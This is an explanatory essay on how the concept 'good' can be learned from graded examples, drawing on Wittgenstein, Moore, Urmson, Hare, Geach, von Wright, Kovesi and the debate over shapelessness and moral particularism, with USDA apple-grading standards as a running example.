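# Learning the concept "good" from graded examples

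## What is at issue when someone learns "good" from examples?

Most people learn the word "good" from examples rather than a definition. A parent praises one act and scolds another, a teacher marks an essay, or a cook tastes a sauce and approves of it. Philosophers disagree about whether learners acquire a standard they can apply to things nobody has judged yet, or only a habit of responding to whatever features happened to accompany the praise. This question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral and other evaluative words mean and whether anything makes judgements that use them true. Psychologists who study how people form categories also have relevant evidence.

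### Six apples

Suppose a fruit grower wants a new worker to sort apples. The grower explains nothing and hands over six apples already graded from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The worker measures how much of each apple's skin is red, and uses a tester to measure how firm its flesh is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Apple | Red skin (%) | Firmness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 28 | 33 | 2 |
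| 3 | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| 4 | 57 | 59 | 3 |
| 5 | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| 6 | 93 | 90 | 5 |

Each row is a graded example, meaning a case shown to a learner with a verdict on it. Redness and firmness are descriptive features, which are properties one can state without saying whether they are good or bad. In this batch they rise together. The worker might therefore grade by redness, with a 1 for anything up to 20, a 2 for anything from 21 to 40, and so on up to 5. That rule fits all six grades, but so do the same bands applied to firmness. A seventh apple that is 90 per cent red and has a firmness of 25 would be a 5 by redness and a 2 by firmness, and the table doesn't show which grade is right.

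The grower sells to people who like crunchy apples, so firmness is a criterion, a feature that counts towards calling a thing of this kind good. Redness is only a descriptive correlate, a feature that tends to go with high grades but does not make the apples good. The worker cannot tell from the table which feature is which. If the grower packed gift baskets, looks would matter and redness might be a criterion too.

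Criteria can also go out of date. The grower might prize firmness because firm apples last until spring in an unheated barn, and then buy a cold store in which soft apples last just as well. A worker who had learned only that firm apples are good would go on grading by firmness, but one who knew what the grades were for could see that firmness should no longer be a criterion. The standard is what makes a verdict correct or incorrect, and it allows someone to judge a criterion right, wrong or obsolete.

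### Any finite set of cases fits many rules

More apples help only to a limited extent. If the grower gives the seventh apple a 2, the worker can rule out grading by redness and grading by the average of the two readings, which fits the first six apples but would give the seventh a 3. Grading by firmness alone and grading by the lower of the two readings both still fit, and the worker would need to see the grade of a firm, pale apple to tell them apart. Once the worker starts to measure sweetness, size and weight, there are more possible rules to consider.

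With numbers the point can be made exact. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) has a learner watching someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. The formula *n*² + *n* − 1 produces these terms, and it makes the next one 41. But so does any formula of the form

*n*² + *n* − 1 + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5)

because the added product is zero for each of the first five terms. The sixth term is now 41 + 120*c*, and a suitable choice of *c* will make it any number at all. One can do the same to any finite list.

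Wittgenstein was more interested in a pupil who goes wrong without any algebra. The pupil has learned to write number series on request and passed tests on numbers up to 1000. Told to continue "+2" beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, he answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because the pupil's rule (add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on) fits all of them. Wittgenstein traced the paradox that rules settle nothing to the mistaken assumption that a learner must always choose an interpretation of the rule. He thought people also show their grasp of a rule directly, in what they count as following it or going against it. He also distinguished teaching that is meant to apply only to the examples given from teaching that "points beyond" them. Teaching "good" is plainly the second kind.

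The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem about prediction, which Roberts (2014) states in *Again With the Grue!* using Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time *T*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before *T*. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit past observations equally well, but they conflict about emeralds first seen after *T*. Everybody knows to predict that those will be green, but explaining why that prediction is better has turned out to be very hard. Roberts offers a new solution because the familiar ones did not satisfy him.

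A teacher can usually ignore rivals like "grue", or a rule that changes at 1000, because nobody is tempted by them. The apple case is a more practical worry, because a worker could sensibly try grading by redness. Disputes about "good" tend to be like the apple case. Someone who has heard adults approve of many pleasant things that people also wanted could sensibly conclude that good things are the pleasant ones, or the wanted ones.

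### Why "good" is harder than "red"

People call knives, dinners, parents and promises good, but the features that count are different each time. In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach explained this by the grammar of the word. "Is a red book" splits into "is a book" and "is red". "Good" works more like "small". A small elephant is not a small animal, and in the same way "good" can't be separated from its noun. Geach held that "good" and "bad" always work like this, which is probably too strong, since a person can think a nuclear missile is an excellent missile and still think it is a bad thing. But even if "good" only often works this way, that is a problem for a learner, who may master "good apple" completely and still not know what makes a knife good.

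The teachers may also be wrong, even when they all agree. Whole societies have wrongly approved of slavery, whereas it is hard to see how everyone with normal sight could be mistaken in calling a tomato red in daylight. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that we want to know from ethical teachers what is good, not how people use the word or even what they approve of. A rule that fits every label will reproduce every mistake in the labels, so the correct rule may fit only most of them.

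Some evaluative words give a learner more guidance than "good" does about which features matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thin terms such as "good", "bad" and "right", which evaluate but describe little, with thick terms such as "cruel", "tactful" and "selfish", which do both. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced these labels in 1985, though R. M. Hare had drawn much the same distinction in 1952. An act cannot be selfish unless the agent gives some priority to herself over others, so a child learning "selfish" knows roughly what to look for. "Good" gives no such guidance, though "good knife" gives some because it restricts the search to knives. But a thick term can also build a teacher's error into the vocabulary. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" may be able to pick out everything that others call lewd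 and still see nothing in it to condemn.

It is also not always clear which words are purely descriptive. "Square" and "wombat" obviously are, but "honest" is hard to classify, and philosophers have found no neutral test that works for every word.

### What a learner can take for granted

Almost everyone accepts that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some descriptive feature. Philosophers call this supervenience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second embezzlement could not be right if it were otherwise exactly like the first, including the sum, the method, the clients' trust, what the manager did with the money and all the consequences. As a constraint on judges, supervenience implies that anyone who treats two such cases as ethically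 different has made a mistake, as the grower would by giving different grades to two apples that are alike in every respect.

This principle is weaker than it looks. Grading apples by redness respects it, and so does grading them by firmness. Two apples with the same redness and firmness can even get different grades without violating it, since they may differ in taste. In the strong form that philosophers usually discuss, the principle is that, necessarily, if a thing has some ethical property *F*, then it has some underlying property *G* such that, necessarily, everything with *G* has *F*. *G* need not be simple. It could be the complete description of one embezzlement, down to the last coin, and a learner who knew it could judge only exact duplicates of that embezzlement. Supervenience is therefore compatible with shapelessness, the claim that the things an evaluative term applies to have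 nothing in common that one can state in descriptive terms.

To say that one set of properties supervenes on another is to say that the two vary together, which also leaves open why they do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers now widely agree that supervenience doesn't capture everything they mean when they say one thing determines another. The choice of underlying properties is also contested. If goodness is pleasantness, as some have held, then pleasantness is itself an ethical property, and it would be odd to list it among the non-ethical properties on which goodness depends.

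### Moore on "good" and "yellow"

Nobody teaches "good" by definition, and Moore's explanation was that it has none. We can define a horse by listing its parts and properties, and we can even describe a chimaera to someone who has never seen one, in terms of a lioness, a goat and a snake. Moore thought that "good", like "yellow", was a simple notion that no definition could convey to someone who did not already have it. Physicists can say which light-vibrations go with yellow, but those vibrations are not what anyone means by "yellow", and nobody would have looked for them without first noticing the difference between the colours. Similarly, Moore allowed that all good things may share some further property, and he thought ethics should try to discover it. But he objected that philosophers who found such a property claimed to have defined "good", a mistake he called the naturalistic fallacy.

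His main argument for the view is now known as the open question argument. Applied to pleasure, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "pleasant".
2. Then "Is pleasure good?" asks the same thing as "Is pleasure pleasant?"
3. Nobody who understands the second question can doubt the answer, but people who understand "Is pleasure good?" perfectly well do doubt it.
4. So the two questions differ, and "good" does not mean "pleasant".

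Moore thought that every other definition would fail in the same way, including more elaborate ones such as "what we desire to desire".

The standard reply is that two words can pick out one property without being synonyms. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, and chemists had to discover that water is H₂O. Goodness might likewise be pleasantness, even if the words differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes this objection as very influential from the 1970s on, and also gives Derek Parfit's answer. Parfit argued that to be water is to have whatever underlying structure explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers. This leaves chemists to discover what the structure is, whereas the concept of goodness has no similar gap for a discovery to fill.

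Others doubt that the argument succeeds even about meaning. McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, reports Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's view that a moral word gets its content from a network of connections to typical cases, other moral words and motivation. The network is so large that even a careful speaker would miss some truths about meaning, so a question could feel open when it was not. The argument is safer as a warning than as a proof. If a learner notices that people call pleasant things good, that does not yet show that "good" means "pleasant".

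The comparison with yellow is less helpful for understanding learning itself. A sighted child who is shown a lemon and a buttercup and told they are yellow will probably pick out a yellow car unaided. Moore thought that everyone is constantly aware of the notion of good. If so, examples would only have to attach a word to an idea the learner already has. Moore did not explain how examples attach the word to the idea.

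### Wittgenstein's advice

In section 77 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares defining a vague concept to drawing a sharp copy of a blurred picture. One can copy a blurred red rectangle as a sharp one, but if the colours run together without any outline, a circle or a heart would do as well. He thought that anyone who looks for definitions in ethics or aesthetics is in the latter position. They should ask how we learned the word, "good" for instance, from what sort of examples, and in what language-games, his term for the activities in which words have their use. It would then be easier to see that the word must have a family of meanings. The things we call games are related in this way, resembling one another in overlapping ways without all sharing one feature.

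As an argument, this is weak. A child may learn "triangle" entirely from wooden blocks, but being wooden is not part of the word's meaning. Kuusela, in *Wittgenstein and the unity of good*, accepts that such an inference would be a fallacy and reads the passage as advice on what to do when definitions keep failing, which is to look at how people teach the word and check whether it has several uses. Kuusela's own examples show different uses of "good". When adults tell a child to let another child play with her toys, "good" concerns what she does and, later, why she does it. When fairy tales teach her that all is well in the kingdom once the witch is defeated, "good" concerns a state of affairs she had no part in creating.

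Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein thought that "good" has a family of meanings. G. H. von Wright and Peter Hacker argued that he did not, or should not have, and James Klagge argued that he did. Kuusela sides with Klagge, chiefly because of lectures from 1932–33 in which Wittgenstein said that, given how we learned the word, "it would be astonishing if it had a general meaning" covering all its uses. The lectures settle what he believed in the 1930s but not whether he was right, since varied training could still lead a learner to a single standard.

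### Learning, reference and understanding

The triangle shows why it matters to distinguish how a person learned a word, what the word refers to, and what it is to understand it. How someone learned "good" is a matter of history and psychology: which cases they met, who judged those cases, and what they remembered.

The rule a learner follows in using "good" may not determine what the word refers to. Suppose the worker has settled on redness and calls the soft red apple good. If by "good" he just meant "red", he would be right, and he and the grower would not be disagreeing. It is more natural to say that he is wrong about the apple, and therefore that his word refers to whatever the grower's does, even though his rule is different. The general problem is to explain how our use of a word enables us to talk about one feature of the world and not another, which McPherson calls the problem of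 semantic access.

Understanding is a further issue, because the worker could use the word to refer to the right thing but understand it poorly, or grade the seventh apple correctly by luck. Wittgenstein noted that even the correct formula might occur to a pupil who doesn't understand the series. We judge understanding by what the pupil goes on to do, and no particular number of correct terms entitles us to say that he understands the series.

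## Can "good" be taught by giving its criteria?

The grower could have spared the worker some guessing by writing down the criteria, for instance that firm apples get high marks and colour doesn't count. Packing sheds do use such lists, and the Oxford philosopher J. O. Urmson (1950), in *On Grading*, took them as a model for evaluation in general. If a list can teach "good apple", could enough lists teach "good"?

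### Urmson on grading

Urmson started with someone who picks more apples than he can eat at once and sorts them into apples to store, apples to eat soon and throw-outs. He called this "grading" and the words for the piles "grading labels". "Good", "bad" and "indifferent" are labels for almost anything, while "Extra Fancy" is a specialised label the fruit trade uses for apples. People apply a label by accepted criteria, such as size, shape and freedom from blemishes. An official body may set the criteria for a trade label, but people usually agree only roughly on the criteria for "good".

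"Extra Fancy" means more than its criteria, because a worker could apply the criteria without knowing that he was grading apples. Suppose he has three boxes marked X, Y and Z, and a card giving the size, shape and colour of the apples that belong in each. He could fill the boxes without a mistake and still have no idea whether box X held the best apples or the worst. More detail about size and colour wouldn't help him.

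Urmson therefore denied that a label means the same as its criteria, that a grader detects some extra quality in the apple, or that he merely expresses a feeling about it. This last view, emotivism, was influential at the time. Brand Blanshard, in *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism*, traced its decline partly to its denial that there are any moral judgements, which clashed too openly with what people ordinarily mean. Urmson held that "to describe is to describe, to grade is to grade", and that neither reduces to the other. The worker's card also gives him no way to grade the criteria themselves, which Urmson said people do when, for example, they call one moral code more enlightened than another.

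### A good shade of red

The United States Department of Agriculture still has an apple grade named Extra Fancy. The *United States Standards for Grades of Apples* (2002), available in the online Code of Federal Regulations, define it along with U.S. Fancy, U.S. No. 1 and U.S. Utility. The grades are mostly voluntary (Federal Register, 2002), though exported apples generally have to reach at least U.S. No. 1.

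For twelve red varieties, the top three grades depend partly on colour. A Red Delicious needs red on 66 per cent of its skin to be Extra Fancy, 40 per cent to be Fancy and 25 per cent to be No. 1. For a McIntosh the figures are 50, 33 and 25. Every grade requires apples that are mature but not overripe, so firmness matters only at the extremes. If the grower's apples were Red Delicious, an inspector would partly agree with the worker who graded by redness. The soft red apple that the grower would mark 2 could be Extra Fancy if it had no serious blemishes and was not overripe.

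The inspector must judge the shade of red as well as estimate its area, and here the criterion for a good apple uses the word "good" twice. The skin must have "a good shade of solid red characteristic of the variety". A paler apple can still qualify for the grade if enough extra skin is red to give it "as good an appearance" as an apple that just meets the minimum.

The department's solution is to sell samples, in a folder of colour plates. For the twelve varieties, the plates show the poorest red that still counts as good, the poorest that can compensate by covering more skin, and shades that don't count as colour. USDA's *Shipping Point and Market Inspection Instructions for Apples* (2005) adds a rule of thumb that the paler red has to cover twice the area. By that rule, a Red Delicious in the paler red can be Fancy if the colour covers 80 per cent of the skin, but it can't be Extra Fancy,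 which would require 132 per cent. A McIntosh that is pale red all over just qualifies as Extra Fancy.

Inspectors may not need the concept "good" to grade an apple's shade, but it would be harder to do without it when grading defects. For shade, the department might replace the plates with a colour meter, and an inspector who only matches skins to plates may already use "good shade" in what Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, for whatever reds other people call good. For defects, an apple is too bruised to be Extra Fancy if it has a bruise more than an eighth of an inch deep or five-eighths of an inch across, or any combination of smaller bruises that spoils its appearance or eating quality more than one such bruise would. eCFR likewise counts as an injury any "equally objectionable variation" of the defects it lists. Nobody could list every way in which an apple can be spoiled, so the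 drafters measured some typical cases, in effect giving graded examples in words, and left inspectors to judge the rest by comparison.

A pressure tester measures firmness in pounds, but the same reading can mean different stages of ripeness in different varieties. A reading of 12 pounds makes a Delicious apple "firm ripe" but a Winesap "ripe", which is one stage softer. USDA also tells inspectors to chew a slice, press the apple with a thumb and notice how it cuts, and it leaves the final decision to their judgement. It warns them that although the background colour of a red apple normally turns from green to yellow as the flesh softens, apples in cold storage may stay green when they are ripe. An inspector who had learned to take green as a sign of firmness would misjudge those apples.

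Other authorities have relied on "good" even more openly. The European Commission's *Regulation (EEC) No 1641/71* (1971) first required Class I apples and pears to be "of good quality" and then gave details. In the New Zealand Gazette's *Fruit Grading Standards*, "Good" was the name of a grade, probably the third best, since it was listed after "Extra fancy" and "Fancy".

### Hare on meaning and criteria

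R. M. Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, gave an argument that does not depend on apples or on any other single kind of thing:

1. The criteria for a good apple are different from the criteria for a good knife, and different again for other kinds of thing.
2. If the meaning of "good" were its criteria, the word would have a different meaning for each kind, and we would have to learn it afresh every time.
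3. We don't learn it afresh. Someone who has picked up the word from a few kinds of thing can use it of a new kind, and can understand other people who do so, before he knows the criteria for that kind.
4. So the meaning of "good" is not its criteria.

Hare thought that we use "good" to commend things, whatever their kind. He therefore distinguished the word's descriptive meaning from its evaluative meaning. The descriptive meaning is the information people can get from the word when they share criteria. Among growers who all prize firmness, anyone who hears that an apple is good can infer that it is firm. The evaluative meaning lies in the word's use to guide choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains this in terms of imperatives: to say "X is a good F" is to prescribe choosing X, for someone who is choosing an F.

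Hare took the evaluative meaning to be primary, partly because it is constant and partly because people can use it to change the criteria. Once the cold store is running, the grower might say that a soft, sweet apple is a good apple. If "good apple" meant "firm apple", he would be contradicting himself. But the worker can understand that he is recommending soft apples and has changed the criteria.

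### Learning to drive

On this account, someone who learns "good" from examples has to learn both that the word commends and what the criteria are for particular kinds of thing. Hare believed that learning to do something always means learning a principle. Someone learning to drive, for example, learns to change gear whenever the engine makes a certain noise. If he learned only to change gear on one particular occasion, he would always need an instructor to tell him when to do it again. The instructor seldom states the principle. He shows the pupil what to do, lets him try, and praises or criticises the result. The pupil may become a good driver without being able to state the principle, just as trappers know where to set a trap but often cannot explain why.

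The principles also change with use. A pupil taught always to signal before stopping may have to brake for a child who leaps in front of the car. He keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling, and from then on he accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies. Hare called this a decision of principle, because the pupil has settled how to treat every case of that sort.

Driving instructors have to teach some of what to do before they explain the reasons, because a pupil can't work out the rules from their purpose alone. Hare pointed out that "avoid causing avoidable inconvenience" covers a good deal of driving, but "inconvenience" is itself a value-word, and a beginner doesn't yet know which situations count. Similarly, a new inspector doesn't know what counts as "a good shade of red" until he has seen the plates.

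Sometimes people are taught principles but never learn the reasons for them. Hare described a generation that inherits settled principles and follows them without thinking. A long war or an industrial revolution then changes the conditions of life, and the next generation finds that the old principles no longer suit the new conditions. They cannot tell which ones to keep, because they were brought up to follow principles and had very little practice in deciding on them.

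Hare is surely right that someone who can drive only on the roads where he practised has not learned to drive. But the claim that we always learn a principle is less informative than it sounds. Wittgenstein's pupil who wrote 1000, 1004, 1008 was following a principle too, and so was the worker who graded by redness. Hare's driver finds out which of his decisions were wrong from his instructor's corrections and from seeing effects such as a collision. Someone learning "good" is also corrected, but he may not yet know which effects are bad, since that is part of what he is trying to learn.

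### Geach's reply

Peter Geach thought the second step of Hare's argument was a plain fallacy. In *Good and Evil* he compared "good" with "square of". The square of 2 is twice 2, and the square of 3 is three times 3. We can't get every square by multiplying by the same number, but nobody concludes that "square of" is ambiguous or that squaring isn't a kind of multiplying. In the same way, one set of features can make a knife good and another a stomach, while "good" keeps a single, descriptive meaning. Geach held that the meaning of the noun settles what "good" describes, regardless of people's tastes.

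Geach also answered the claim that we can understand "good hygrometer" without knowing that hygrometers are for measuring humidity. He replied that somebody who doesn't know this doesn't know what "hygrometer" means, and so doesn't know what "good hygrometer" means either. Such a person knows only how to find out, just as someone can know how to work out the square of the number of people on the island of Sark without knowing how many people live there.

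The Sark example supports Hare on one point, because a person who has no idea how many people live on Sark can still understand "square of" perfectly. So both philosophers accept that someone who has learned "good" has learned something general that is not on any list of criteria. Hare thinks it is a way of commending things, while Geach thinks it is more like a mathematical function that takes a kind of thing and returns the criteria for that kind.

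Geach's best evidence against Hare is that people often call things good without commending them. Someone who understands cricket but doesn't care about it can explain what a good batting wicket is, and a person who calls a man a good burglar is not normally recommending him. Hare could say that "good burglar" still guides anyone who happens to want a burglar. Geach agreed that people who want an A will normally choose one they think is good, but he denied that guiding choice was the word's primary meaning.

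If "good" is a function, we still need to explain how it maps a noun to a set of criteria. Geach's comparison with "big" doesn't help much. *The Semantics of Good and Right as Gradable Adjectives* (2020) treats "good" as a word like "tall", which we use to assign a thing a degree on a scale. But "tall" always concerns height, and the noun affects only how much height is enough. With "good", the noun must also determine what the scale measures, such as crunchiness, smooth cutting or accurate humidity readings.

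### What a knife is for

G. H. von Wright showed how teaching "good" by its criteria could work for tools in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of his book *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). A thing belongs to some kinds only if it can serve a particular purpose. A hammer, for example, must be able to drive in nails, and a good hammer does this well. A knife with a heavy handle may also drive in nails well, which makes it good as a hammer, though it is not a good hammer.

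Von Wright's main example is a man carving meat who says that the sharper of two knives is better. This judgement depends on two connections. The first is causal, in that sharper knives cut more smoothly, though this may not be true for every material. The second is that a knife that cuts more smoothly is better for this man, which von Wright thought followed logically from the man's wanting smooth slices. If the man were cutting the pages of a book, sharpness would be no particular advantage.

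Geach's account therefore needs an addition. To know the criteria for a good knife, one must know how the user wants the job done and which features of a knife help to do it that way, as well as what knives are for. Firmness could stop being a criterion for good apples because the customers' tastes changed or, as with the cold store, because a causal fact changed.

Some verdicts aren't based on anything a learner could find by examining the object. Von Wright imagined a man who prefers one knife to another because it belonged to his grandfather. The man calls it better, but in von Wright's view he is only expressing a liking, not judging how well the knife serves its purpose. An apprentice who heard the verdict without the explanation might spend a long time looking for a difference between the blades that would justify it.

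Von Wright did not think that all goodness was of this sort. Being good at something, which he called technical goodness, can have its own tests. Chess players show they are good by winning. Doctors show it by curing people, so brilliant results at medical school are only a symptom of being a good doctor. He doubted that there was any such test in the creative arts. He gave separate accounts of the goodness of healthy organs, pleasant things and things that benefit someone, and did not regard them all as kinds of one general goodness.

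### Kinds without a function

Geach's account works less well for nouns that don't imply a purpose, such as "apple". Someone can know that an apple is the fruit of a certain tree without knowing whether people will eat it raw, press it for cider or feed it to pigs. The worker knew what apples were, but that didn't help him. "Dessert apple" would have narrowed the possibilities. Sunsets are harder still, because people admire them without using them for anything.

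Geach thought the noun "event" was too empty to provide any standard of goodness, and he accepted the awkward consequence that it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. He allowed that it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. But an excellent missile can still be a bad thing, which counts against Geach's view.

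The important phrases for ethics are "good man" and "good human act", which Geach admitted were much more difficult. He argued that calling a way of acting good is bound to guide choice, because everyone has to choose how to act, whereas not everyone needs a knife. This explains why the criteria for good acts matter to everybody, but Geach did not try to say what they are. Von Wright thought that the noun "act" did not help to identify them, because there is no excellence peculiar to acts, and so calling something a good act does not mean that it is good as an act.

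Replying to Geach in 1957, Hare agreed that nobody can fully explain "hygrometer" without saying what hygrometers are for, but denied that "man" was such a word. We can tell which creatures are human beings without agreeing on what human beings ought to be like. One could redefine "man" to include a purpose, but people who disagreed about how to live would then disagree about which purpose to include. This seems right, and it means that nobody can learn what makes a person good just by learning what "person" means. But it does not show that the criteria ultimately rest on a decision, as Hare believed. They might depend on what human beings need, which is not part of the meaning of "person".

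### Kovesi on the point of a word

The philosopher Julius Kovesi thought that much of this debate had started from a bad comparison. In *Moral Notions* (2004, first published 1967), he observed that philosophers kept contrasting "good" with "yellow" as if "yellow" were a typical descriptive word. We call a thing yellow because it has one recognisable quality, but tables can be round or square, wooden or iron, with three legs or four, and no final list of such features settles what is a table. Kovesi called these variable features the material elements of a notion, and the reason we group such different things together its formal element. For tables, the formal element is roughly that people who sit on chairs need a flat surface at a convenient height.

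This makes supervenience look less peculiar to ethics. Two letter boxes can differ only in colour, but as Kovesi pointed out, two pieces of furniture cannot differ only in that one is a table and the other isn't, even though "table" is not an evaluative word.

One of Kovesi's examples is the notion of an inadvertent act. A man reaches for the salt and knocks over a teapot with his elbow. Another day he jumps back from a wave and destroys a sandcastle. These acts don't look alike, and nobody would search for a third example by thinking about elbows or waves. In both cases the damage was a by-product of something else the man was doing, and it would be unfair to blame him for it. Kovesi thought that people formed the notion because they needed to blame and excuse one another.

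Someone who sees this can apply the notion to new cases. If a man hums while he works and wakes a baby next door that he had no reason to think was there, he has woken it inadvertently, though he has broken nothing and made no sudden movement. The point of the notion also rules out some cases that seem to fit. If the man should reasonably have noticed the teapot, he was clumsy, even if his elbow moved in exactly the same way.

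This explains well how people recognise new cases once they know why they have the word, but it is less clear how they learn why they have it. The teapot and the sandcastle also fit the rule "breaking things by a sudden movement". A learner has to judge what a person should reasonably have noticed, much as the inspector has to judge a good shade of red. Presumably children learn this from years of blaming and excusing, and from seeing which excuses other people accept.

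The reasons for having a notion can change as well. In an example Kovesi took from J. L. Austin, any object that would lift a load in the right way was a lever before anyone manufactured levers. Once shops stocked them, buying and selling introduced new criteria. Something similar seems to have happened with apples. A dealer who buys a truckload unseen has a use for an eighth-of-an-inch limit on bruises, while a family picking fruit for supper has none.

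Kovesi described "good" as the most general word of commendation, and he thought it was no more typical of evaluative words than "yellow" is of descriptive ones. If "good" has a point of its own, it is presumably to pick out which things of a kind to choose or favour. The worker with boxes X, Y and Z did not know this point, but telling him would not help him decide where to put the next apple. With "good table" he could rely on the point of "table", because a good table is one that meets the need for tables well.

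"Act" has no such point. Kovesi's moral examples are narrower notions, such as lying, cheating and revenge, which we have because we want to avoid or promote certain things and to blame or excuse people for them. Someone who had mastered all these notions would know a lot about which acts are bad, but would still need a more general word to ask whether their teachers were right about what to blame people for.

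## How can examples teach a word whose instances share no descriptive feature?

Knocking over a teapot and flattening a sandcastle look nothing alike, but Kovesi could at least explain why people group the two acts together. According to the shapelessness thesis, which some philosophers think may be true of evaluative words, the acts we correctly call cruel, or kind, or good have no descriptive feature in common, however carefully we describe them. But children learn these words from a limited number of acts that other people have already judged. If those acts share no descriptive feature, it is hard to see how they could help a child judge the next one.

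### McDowell's outsider

Hare divided the meaning of an evaluative word into a description and a commendation, which suggests that someone could learn the description without caring about the commendation. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, illustrates this with the Kumi, a tribe that the philosopher Allan Gibbard invented. When the Kumi see that somebody has killed a member of another group in the face of danger, they call the act "gopa" and then glory in it. A visitor who found the glorying repulsive could still learn to use the word correctly.

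John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that real evaluative words may not work like this. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that people who call an act courageous are noticing a descriptive feature of it and adding their admiration.
2. Then an outsider could learn to notice that feature without trying to understand what they admire.
3. So he could learn which acts they call courageous, including new ones, while their admiration remained a complete mystery to him.
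4. It is doubtful that an outsider could do this for every evaluative word.
5. So it is doubtful that there is always a descriptive feature for him to notice.

The outsider has to try to understand the admiration, even if he doesn't share it. Croom quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy that someone from another culture who missed the evaluative point of such a word could not predict how locals use it from descriptive similarities alone.

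Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects some cases that make this plausible. Margaret Little observed that it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease somebody who is easily hurt or leave a person off the guest list for a party, whereas a spinal tap is painful but not cruel. Simon Kirchin pointed out that it might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a small child who badly wants it, but kind to refuse if it might rot her teeth, and kinder to share it if someone has just hurt her feelings. Croom adds that courage can't just be strength and determination in the face of conflict, because a man who wants to read in a room full of crying babies might show both by slapping every one of them, which wouldn't be courageous.

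These cases show that short descriptions fail, but a longer one might succeed. Croom replies that if we amend the definition of courage to rule out foolish or derogatory acts, we are using evaluative words again. That is true of those amendments, but a descriptive one might still work. For example, a rule about hitting people who pose no threat would deal with the babies. Väyrynen found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen saw anyone defend was Kirchin's, that the thesis is true for all we know, to which Väyrynen answers that for all he knows it is false.

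The outsider may also fail because he lacks descriptive facts about people's purposes, not because he lacks an evaluative outlook. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, describes an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, while a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common, and still not know why anyone called them pious. The example resembles the old story of Lao Laizi, who at seventy played like a child so that his parents would not feel old. That explanation mentions only what the son did and how he hoped his parents would feel, yet a foreigner who hears it can probably go on to recognise other acts of filial piety.

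Words that aren't evaluative can raise the same difficulty. Väyrynen points out that nobody can say what all painful things have in common without using the notion of pain, and that biologists' terms for bodily structures may not match any grouping in terms of genes or molecules. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers, which can't be grouped together in the terms of physics because those terms don't include purpose. Yet children have no trouble with tin openers. A set of things can lack a pattern in one descriptive vocabulary and have a clear one in another, so anyone who claims that cruel acts are shapeless has to mean that they lack a pattern in every descriptive vocabulary.

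### Features that change sides

Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on true general principles. He argued that a feature which usually counts in favour of an act can count against it in another setting, a view philosophers call holism about reasons. Peter Levine's *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism* repeats two of his examples. Returning what you have borrowed is usually good, but not if you learn that the lender stole it. Telling the truth is usually good, but willingly telling it to a Gestapo agent would be regrettable, even about the time of day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way.

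If holism is true, a learner can't just list good features and count how many an act has. But holism does not make right acts shapeless. "Return what you borrow unless the lender stole it" is a short general rule, and it predicts the reversal Dancy described. A particularist can infer shapelessness from reversals only if the exceptions are endless and follow no order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* does say that the chief motive for particularism is the observation that exceptions to principles are common and often have exceptions of their own.

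Dancy's opponents use such cases too. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith imagine that we learn that someone has broken a promise, and judge that she acted wrongly. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she acted rightly. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict. A particularist will see the start of an endless series of exceptions, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith saw that each change of verdict followed new descriptive information. The example includes only three verdicts, which is too few to show who is right.

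### The argument from patterns

Jackson, Pettit and Smith thought that the way people learn moral words settles the matter. All three had worked in Canberra, and Tsu calls them the Canberrans. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person who learns the word "right" meets only finitely many acts that others have judged.
2. Once she has learned it, she can apply it correctly to acts that were not among them.
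3. The best explanation is that right acts have something in common, and that the examples enabled her to latch onto it.
4. Two acts cannot differ in rightness unless they also differ descriptively. So whatever right acts have in common, it must be possible to give it in descriptive terms, however complicated.
5. So there is a descriptive pattern in right acts, and "right" is not shapeless.

If this works, it also counts against the kind of particularism that denies that any principles link descriptive features to moral verdicts, because "acts that fit this pattern are right" would be such a principle.

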